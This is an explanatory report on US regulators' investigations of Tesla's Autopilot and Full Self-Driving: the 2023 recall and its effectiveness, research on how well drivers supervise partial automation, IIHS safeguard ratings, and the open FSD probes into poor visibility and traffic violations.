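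NHTSA acknowledges that it does not know the crash rate. It attributes this to gaps in the data that Tesla's cars send to the company, which leave Tesla unaware of some crashes, even severe ones. But NHTSA says it based its finding on how each crash happened, including how long the hazard was visible, whether the driver could reasonably have avoided it and what the car did, rather than on a simple comparison of crash counts. It concluded that a pattern of frontal crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided was enough to establish a safety defect.

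That reply is right about the question NHTSA had to answer. NHTSA alleged that Tesla's controls did not adequately keep drivers engaged. How often the warnings brought back a driver who had stopped paying attention would be a better measure of that than a rate per mile driven, but NHTSA did not have that figure either. It did have an explanation of why the check failed, which was that torque on the steering wheel is a poor indicator of where the driver is looking. Because the mechanism is known and dozens of crashes fit it, the finding does not depend on a rate.

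The argument is strongest for the override crashes, which could not have happened in a car without lane steering. It is reasonably strong for the frontal crashes, especially the 19 in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more, because a driver who stopped paying attention in an ordinary car for that long would often have drifted out of the lane before reaching the hazard. It is weakest for the low-traction crashes, nearly a third of the 467, because cars without Autopilot also skid on wet roads and NHTSA published no evidence that a person steering would have kept these cars on the road.

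The objection does hold against the broader claim that Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented. Neither the 467 crashes nor the three fatal crashes the NTSB investigated are enough to show whether that is true. NHTSA did not make this claim, though people who quote its figures sometimes imply it.

### What the recall changed

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall for all 2,031,220 of its American cars with Autosteer. Tesla conceded in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it was acting to resolve the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

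NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". This is true of the sentence about misuse, but NHTSA somewhat overstated the rest of the agreement, because Tesla had agreed to a remedy without agreeing that its design had led drivers into misuse.

The remedy was a software update with five parts. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, covers each in turn.

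| Problem | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without noticing | A setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With it on, an accidental override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road; the driver can switch it off again |
| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls there | Autopilot still works off the highway |
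| Drivers stop attending as soon as it is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later altered its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers stop attending during the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | As NHTSA describes it, each shut-off takes three strikes |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

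The first change was the best of the five because it altered what the car did after a mistake instead of relying on the driver to read a warning. Even a distracted driver is likely to notice the car slowing sharply. But owners had to find the setting in a menu, and NHTSA's testers were able to change it while driving.

The rest of the remedy mostly added warnings and penalties, and the system otherwise worked as before. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* states that neither the recall nor the remedy disabled Autosteer. None of the five changes restricted Autosteer to highways, made it yield to a driver's steering, renamed it or addressed slippery roads.

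The remedy was limited partly because of how the recall described the defect. NHTSA had found that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for such a permissive system, and Tesla could have fixed this by strengthening the checks or restricting the system. The recall report mentioned only the checks, so making them stricter was enough to address the defect as described. Tesla was also recalling the cars voluntarily, and NHTSA would have had to order a recall to get more. Koopman said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy" to find out how little the agency would accept. That is a judgement about Tesla's motive, but leaving the one-pull setting off by default is hard to explain on safety grounds.

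NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, as having received the update by late January 2026.

### The recall query

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had the update, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal, six involved low traction and five involved inadvertent overrides, so every type of crash that had led to the recall was still occurring.

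The 20 crashes in four and a half months show that the remedy did not end these crashes, but they are almost no help in judging whether it made them rarer. The monthly rate was lower than in the year to August 2023, when Tesla reported about 17 crashes a month in the same three groups, but the two figures are not comparable. The 20 came from a preliminary count limited to cars with the update, at a time when Tesla was still sending the update out and was often late with its crash reports.

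In a more worrying test at NHTSA's research centre, testers covered the cabin camera and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the sequence of warnings began. The recall may have changed the warnings little for drivers who block the camera, and perhaps for owners of older cars that never had one.

NHTSA also asked about two updates that Tesla had issued outside the recall, one to reduce crashes from hydroplaning and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes that become turn-only. Both related to conditions that the agency had raised with Tesla before the recall. In 2021, when Tesla improved Autopilot's detection of emergency lights with an ordinary update, NHTSA had also asked why it had not filed a recall. Filing a recall matters because the company then also has to report how many cars it has fixed.

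In its letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA made 17 requests of Tesla. These included every engineering and human-factors reason for the one-pull setting, and a list of Tesla jobs dealing with human factors. NHTSA also asked for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, with and without the remedy, and the number of warnings the cars had issued. It needed the mileage to judge whether the remedy worked, because that requires a before-and-after comparison, although mileage had not been essential to finding a defect.

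Tesla sent its first answers on 1 July 2024. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), the company requested confidentiality for the entire response, so there is no public version. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) shows that Tesla then had until 28 August to explain how it had designed the remedy and why it had left the other updates out. According to a second memo, NHTSA gave Tesla another week to submit attachments on those updates because of technical problems with the agency's new response website.

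As of December 2026, the query appears to still be open. NHTSA has not published what Tesla told it or any finding on whether the remedy was adequate. The delay does not necessarily mean that the agency is preparing to demand more. NHTSA took over four years to close a 2022 investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, and it did so in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

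Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identify three more fatal US crashes from federal filings and question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, which would help show whether a car had the recall update when it crashed.

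## Experiments on how well people supervise driver assistance

NHTSA's review could not show how much of the Tesla drivers' inattention came from Autopilot, because it had no comparison with manual driving. Researchers have studied this more directly by recording what people do with their eyes and hands while using driver assistance on test tracks, in simulators and on their own commutes.

### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

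A driver supervising a good driver-assistance system is watching for something that seldom happens, and people's vigilance (their ability to keep noticing rare events) declines on such tasks. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, add that highway driving is already undemanding and automation makes it duller, so drivers find something else to do. Drivers also trust the system more with each uneventful mile, even if they have not yet met a situation it cannot handle.

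The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such problems ironies of automation in 1983. People become less ready to step in as the machine becomes more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 1,000 miles, and its driver catches 99 out of 100 of them. The car then crashes once per 100,000 miles. If the software improves tenfold but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 out of 100, the crash rate stays the same. If the driver catches 95, it halves. Better software can therefore make supervised driving safer even when drivers pay less attention, as long as the share of mistakes they miss grows by a smaller factor than the software's mistake rate falls.

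To take over, the driver also needs time to see the hazard, understand it and act. At 70 mph a car covers about 103 feet a second, so it travels about 360 feet during a two-second glance away and a 1.5-second response, before the brakes come on. In more than half of the frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. If a stationary obstacle came into view five seconds ahead just as that glance began, the driver would have about 150 feet left for braking and would hit it at roughly 40 mph. A driver who was already looking ahead could stop well short of it.

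*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 study that reported takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. At 70 mph, a car travels about half a mile in 25.7 seconds. Drivers hurry more in an emergency, so these times don't measure how long a driver needs to avoid a crash. But in most such experiments an alert prompts the driver to take over, whereas the driver of a Level 2 car often has to notice the problem unaided.

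### Drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), an older study, found that looking at the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, much as a lane change revealed the fire engine at Culver City. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent this.

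The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly expected that they would not need to act. A torque sensor and a camera could both have rated them attentive.

The 28% figure is not an estimate for public roads. With only 76 drivers, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19% to 39%, and the figure includes people who hit a bag, which some of them may have thought harmless. People on a test track may also assume that the organisers would not let them get hurt. On the other hand, the drivers had only half an hour to build trust in the system, far less than in a year of commuting. The 21 cases are enough to show that this failure can happen, and that finding does apply to public roads.

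Better training may help. DeGuzman (2019) taught 16 participants to recognise predictable failures. The participants adjusted their monitoring before those failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than in unpredictable ones. But drivers can only learn a system's weaknesses if these stay the same for a while, and the test cars in a single study by Mueller and colleagues ran 12 versions of Tesla's software.

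### A month with Volvo's driver assistance

Field studies are less controlled than test-track experiments, but they show what people do when nobody has staged a hazard. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each between 2016 and 2019. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that American insurers fund.

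Analysts watched video of 139 hours of highway driving and noted when drivers were doing something that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or adjusting the car's controls. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the percentage of driving time spent on such activities.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
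|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Manual, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, Groups A and B were distracted less with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. In the last two weeks they were distracted more with it on, as one would expect if trust grew with uneventful miles. Group C was distracted for about a third of its time on Pilot Assist throughout.

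Group B's jump to 24.7% calls for caution because it comes from about 36 minutes of driving. Nearly all of that 24.7% was eating, grooming and similar tasks, so one or two long snacks could account for much of the jump. In the last two weeks, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant only for Group B. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and may have preferred quiet stretches where they would have felt free to eat anyway.

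IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported an earlier analysis of group A, in which drivers were, after a month, more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. In the 2024 analysis, group A drivers had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist and 0.6% of the time when driving manually, while group B almost never let go. Hands-free driving therefore varied much more between the groups than distraction did.

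Group C's training may also have affected its drivers' behavior. The researchers stressed the system's benefits to group C and its limits to groups A and B. Group C also had newer software and drove more, so the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan says the team could not tell whether the software changes mattered, but all three groups were more distracted with the technology.

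Other studies have found similar results, and this agreement is stronger evidence than any percentage from 29 people. Reagan and colleagues cite several earlier field studies, including MIT research on where Autopilot users look, in which drivers using assistance spent more time looking down or inside the car. The simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people looked at the speedometer about three times as often when they drove themselves as when the car drove.

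### What Autopilot's warnings taught drivers

Mueller and colleagues gave a Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot, trained them for an hour and a half, and recorded them for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. Autopilot measured attention only by steering torque, although the cars had cabin cameras.

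Autopilot's warnings escalated, starting with a silent message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did nothing for up to 15 seconds, Autopilot added a chime, then two chimes, then a continuous tone while the car slowed down. At that last stage it also locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip. Designers start gently to avoid annoying or startling people, and add sound because a distracted driver may not see a message. Slowing the car makes a collision less severe if the driver is incapacitated, and the lockout is meant for drivers who ignore all the other warnings.

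Drivers learned this sequence quickly. From the first week to the fourth, the estimated rate of silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Over the same weeks, the share of time around silent reminders that drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. They also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

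The warnings therefore made long lapses in attention rarer. But drivers also learned how long they could ignore the road before the system's response became unpleasant, and they used that time to look away. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier warnings and faster escalation would shorten that time, though nobody had yet tested this.

The silent message had the side effect of drawing drivers' eyes from the road to the screen. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before it appeared and 56% of the time while it was on.

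Torque sensing also produced many needless reminders. In about half of the reminders that did not escalate, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers cleared 3% of all reminders with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand.

Four of the 14 drivers received 16 lockouts in total, and one of them received 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them within two seconds. Only one lockout happened in the fourth week, so the penalty may have deterred even the driver who had 12. CBT News reports an earlier IIHS survey in which about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users had experienced a lockout, so lockouts are not confined to a few unusual people.

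Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and all were new to both the car and Autopilot. The researchers coded only the periods around reminders, so they did not measure attention over whole trips or compare it with manual driving. They could not see where the driver was looking during about a third of the silent reminders. The software predates the 2023 recall. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to a current Tesla, but its drivers probably learn in the same way, since people can get used to any predictable delay before a warning.

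### What a camera adds

A cabin camera lets the car warn a driver who looks away from the road for too long. It can detect a driver who holds the wheel while looking at a phone, which torque sensing missed in the fatal Mountain View crash.

People can defeat cameras too. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla owners have used sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves propped in front of the lens. Even a driver who is in clear view and not trying to fool the camera can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Mueller and colleagues note that no system on the market can tell what a driver is thinking, so these systems can only infer attention from behaviour.

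Carmakers disagree about how much driver-monitoring cameras help. BMW told Quartz that its own tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the camera in a system that requires hands on the wheel. BMW was defending its own product, but catching more inattention does not necessarily prevent more crashes.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

In March 2024 IIHS published the first ratings of how well Level 2 systems guard against misuse and inattention. It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists Autopilot and FSD, which was then in beta, among the poor ones.

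| Area | Main requirements | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect a covered camera, a hidden face, a driver looking down, and hands that are not ready to steer | No system met them all; Ford's came closest |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds; a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | Four systems met them; FSD almost did |
| Emergency procedure | Begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, lock the driver out | Only General Motors' Super Cruise met them all |
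| Driver involvement | Driver starts or confirms lane changes; no automatic restart after a long stop or while the driver looks away; lane centring stays on when the driver steers | FSD changed lanes without driver input; both Tesla systems failed the other two requirements |
| Safety features | System works only with seat belt fastened and with emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | Three systems met them |

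Despite its poor rating, FSD had some safeguards and did fairly well on reminders. IIHS tested Tesla software that predated the December 2023 recall. In each area, at least one system performed well, which suggests that carmakers could fix many of the weaknesses with technology they already had.

Mercedes correctly objected, in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024), that the IIHS ratings do not assess how well a system drives. A system that drives poorly but has strict safeguards could outscore a more capable one with lax safeguards, and IIHS presented no evidence that cars with better ratings crash less often. Ford's systems came closest to meeting the monitoring requirements, yet a few brief glances were enough to pass BlueCruise's monitoring before one of the fatal 2024 crashes, a weakness that a test with a covered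 lens does not reveal.

IIHS expected rapid improvements, but it does not appear to have published a second round of these ratings by December 2026. The Tesla Model Y won a top IIHS award in September 2026. The requirements described in IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover areas such as crash tests, headlights and pedestrian crash prevention, so the award does not measure how well FSD keeps its driver attentive.

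### Evidence that drivers do pay attention

Many people supervise these systems competently. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance in ordinary traffic, and studied 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, so they had evidently decided for themselves to intervene.

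Professional supervisors of test vehicles can also learn to anticipate the software's mistakes. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites a study of 26 safety drivers who learned to brake, steer or take over early to cope with their vehicles' faults. Frequent mistakes may keep supervisors alert, so their attention could decline as the software improves.

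These findings do not contradict the field studies. Wang and Zhou recorded only takeovers, so their data omit drivers who missed a hazard but avoided harm by luck. Some of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, and such enthusiasts may watch their cars more closely than most people do. Safety drivers, unlike Tesla's customers, are paid to watch. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and FSD, some of whom knowingly misused the systems because the hands-on-wheel check was easy to bypass.

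Even drivers who respond promptly need time to avoid a collision. In 2,031 of Wang and Zhou's cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision (the time left before impact if neither vehicle changed speed) was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the gap keeps closing until the car has slowed enough, but it means that drivers need to respond before the last moment.

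### Whether strict monitoring backfires

Strict monitoring could cause harm if it led people to switch off a system that helps them. A driver determined to answer a message might turn off the assistance and text while steering with a knee, which is surely worse than texting with the lane centring on. Some drivers are also better off with the system when they cannot drive well. Mukherjee and colleagues mention a man who used FSD to travel 13 miles to a hospital while having a heart attack.

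This argument depends on how much the system helps and how many people would give it up. IIHS says there is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. There is much better evidence for automatic emergency braking, which does not depend on lane centring.

The Volvo study offers a hint about the second question. Drivers in Group C had the most insistent warnings, because Volvo had added escalating colours and tones by then, and they also used Pilot Assist far more than the other groups. Their different training may explain the heavier use, but the warnings did not put them off. Mueller and colleagues also cite survey evidence that many regular users find reminders only mildly annoying, though they dislike lockouts much more.

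Drivers can reasonably complain about needless reminders, since half of Autopilot's silent reminders went to people with a hand on the wheel. A more accurate sensor would address this without giving distracted drivers more time.

Letting drivers steer may also reduce the need for reminders to pay attention. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars whose systems stay on during small steering corrections were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey covered 1,260 owners, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. It recorded only what owners said they would do, and owners who like to steer may choose such cars. Still, the feature is cheap to adopt, and Tesla's systems lacked it in the IIHS tests, switching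 off when drivers steered.

### How Tesla's monitoring has changed

Tesla has been moving FSD away from torque sensing. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that at the end of 2022 Musk agreed with a suggestion that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles on FSD should no longer get reminders to hold the wheel. By December 2025, FSD did not require hands on the wheel at all, and Electrek described a system that tracked the driver's eyes with the cabin camera.

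Steering-wheel torque was a poor measure of attention, so it is reasonable to monitor drivers with a camera instead, but this leaves them somewhat less physically ready to steer. Mueller and colleagues found that drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after a reminder. Frightened people would move faster in an emergency, but a car at 70 mph travels about 270 feet in 2.6 seconds.

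Tesla then seems to have relaxed the limits on phone use. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and that Tesla would allow texting within a month or two, after looking at its safety statistics. According to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive*, an owner using version 14 of FSD later reported getting no warning while looking at a phone, and asked whether he could text. Musk replied on 4 December, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

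Musk's reply contradicted Tesla's Model Y manual, which told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features (quoted in Rogelberg, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, 2025). Texting at the wheel was also illegal in 49 states, and five attention violations could still lead to a suspension from FSD, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). Neither Musk's reply nor one owner's experience establishes how long the software lets a driver look down.

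Alexandra Mueller of IIHS, who led the Autopilot study, told Rogelberg that safety assessments of the technology no longer apply once drivers are encouraged to multitask. This is a serious objection to relying on Tesla's statistics, because any good record FSD had built up by then was achieved with drivers whom the car pressed to watch the road. That record is not evidence of how the software would perform with drivers who were reading their messages.

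In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary about sleeping Tesla drivers. He wanted NHTSA to make sure that manufacturers have adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse, according to *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026). Popa reports that NBC News had collected 43 videos of people dozing or not paying attention in the driver's seat, including 17 that had appeared online in 2026. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told the broadcaster that the taboo had faded as the system improved. The videos don't show how common sleeping is among FSD's 1.7 million paying users, but they suggest that the monitoring can fail or that people can get around it.

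Krishnamoorthi also objected to a prompt that encourages a driver whom the car has detected as drowsy to "stay focused with FSD". A tired driver may well be safer with the car steering, but someone struggling to stay awake is poorly suited to supervising it. The prompt could also persuade drivers to continue when they would otherwise have stopped to rest. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, raises a similar concern about a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old, which is that the people who most need FSD may be the least able to supervise it.

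European regulators have required more preparation. The Dutch authority approved FSD in April 2026 after 18 months of assessment, and drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before using it. A quiz can correct a false belief about what the system does, but the drivers who hit the obstacle on the test track had also received instructions.

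## Federal investigations of Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla did not need approval from any American authority before releasing FSD to customers, so NHTSA has had to judge the software from crashes and complaints. It has opened two defect investigations of FSD, one about poor visibility and one about traffic violations. In 2026, NHTSA and the NTSB also began examining a fatal crash in Katy, Texas.

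### Cameras alone, on almost any road

Tesla told owners to use Autosteer on divided highways without cross traffic. FSD attempts almost any road, including junctions, traffic lights and stop signs. The limits of its operational design domain therefore depend less on the type of road, which the software can check against a map, than on temporary conditions such as low sun or fog. These conditions can arise mid-trip, and a map doesn't show them.

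FSD also relies on cameras alone, so it has no other kind of sensor to use when fog, dust or glare blocks their view. The cars in the NTSB's four Autopilot reconstructions also had forward radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and works much better than cameras in those conditions. Even with radar, the cars at Williston and Culver City hit large vehicles. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021.

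### How degradation detection should work

When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This software is meant to notice when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks how long each step takes:

1. Fog, dust or glare comes into the cameras' view.
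2. The software recognises that visibility has fallen.
3. It decides whether FSD should stay on.
4. It alerts the driver.
5. If FSD is to switch off, it hands control to the driver, possibly after slowing the car.

NHTSA leaves out conditions that the car can clear for itself, such as ordinary rain (with the wipers) and darkness (with the headlights).

The software has to infer from the quality of the image that it might be missing something, which is hard because a picture of fog with a car hidden in it can look much like a picture of fog over an empty road. It also needs a threshold for responding. If the threshold is too sensitive, the car warns the driver or brakes for no reason, and people learn to ignore the warnings. If it is not sensitive enough, the car keeps driving in poor visibility without responding. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of correct detections, misses and false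 alarms in two versions of the software. It also wants to know whether updates that reduced false alarms caused more misses.

At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs about 385 feet to stop. At that speed the car covers 385 feet in about 3.7 seconds, so braking alone cannot prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle if the warning comes any later than that before the car would reach it.

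### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or the like. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

By the time NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

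In 2024, NHTSA was investigating whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, it had narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. This definition suits a system that depends on its driver knowing when to take over.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA does not say when Tesla first learned of the crash, so the report was not necessarily late. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

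Tesla's own analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The update might not have prevented those three, and the analysis implies that the other six would have happened anyway, even though Tesla has little reason to underrate its own fix.

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Other manufacturers have this difficulty too. In its report on Ford's BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) listed two safety issues: manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes under partial automation and the lack of federal requirements for recording data.

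NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars because it includes newer model years. In the opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency extends its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six recent incidents for analysis. NHTSA has not yet concluded that FSD has a defect.

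### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

Several of the 24 numbered requests in the July letter concern whether Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. One is for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits. The document is not public, and its title could refer to anything from a single test to a general argument for keeping radar.

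NHTSA has also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and has requested any testing Tesla did on whether drivers would still respond. A driver who is looking away is more likely to miss a silent yellow message than a red one with a chime, though Tesla may have had a sensible reason for the change, such as too many false alarms.

Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA wants the test results, a list of the cars that use it, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. Even if the technique works as described, it should help less in fog or dust, which hide objects rather than dazzle the camera.

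NHTSA also asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements by the company and Musk was accurate. Two of them concerned visibility. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk had written that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sun. Drivers who believe this have no reason to take over when fog appears. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

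The remaining requests cover monthly mileage by driving mode, the hand positions and activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on, and every form of misuse it considered when designing the system. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA does not appear to have published it.

### Red lights, wrong-way driving and level crossings

In February 2023, ten months before the Autopilot recall, Tesla had already recalled FSD over its behaviour at junctions. The recall covered about 363,000 cars with the beta version. The software could go straight from a turn-only lane, roll through a stop sign, enter a junction on a yellow light without due caution, or respond poorly to a change in the speed limit. The remedy was a software update.

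On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened another preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. The table sorts the reports by behaviour, and some complaints describe more than one.

| Behaviour | Owners' complaints | Crash reports filed by Tesla | Media reports |
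|---|---|---|---|
| Running, or failing to respond properly to, a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The last row includes a behaviour that the 2023 recall was supposed to correct. NHTSA does not date the incidents in its summary, and the investigation includes the beta version, so some may have occurred before the remedy.

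In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect that the fault was repeatable. That would make it more worrying than a random error. NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at that intersection, but if Tesla only corrected its map, similar intersections elsewhere may still have the problem.

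NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) reports that by 3 December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44, along with 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. Complaints may have risen without violations becoming more common, because news of an investigation encourages owners to complain. But many drivers who brake in time to stop the system from running a red light will never report it to the government.

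NHTSA had also added violations at railway level crossings to its definition of the alleged defect. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) relays a driver's account from August 2026 that version 14.3.7, then the latest, had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly driven into a train. One driver's account cannot establish why the car failed to stop, but it suggests that the problem may have persisted through several updates.

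The main question in the investigation is whether drivers had a chance to prevent these violations. According to PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes*, many drivers told regulators that the car had given no warning. NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for its view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Neither Tesla's answers nor any NHTSA findings appear to be public.

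### Katy: FSD engaged, and the accelerator fully pressed

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a T-junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, crossed a driveway and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that a driver-assistance system had been on. The first news stories relied on his statement, although ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that it was unclear what role, if any, the technology had played. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation three days after the crash, its 46th in a decade involving a Tesla with driver assistance or self-driving technology.

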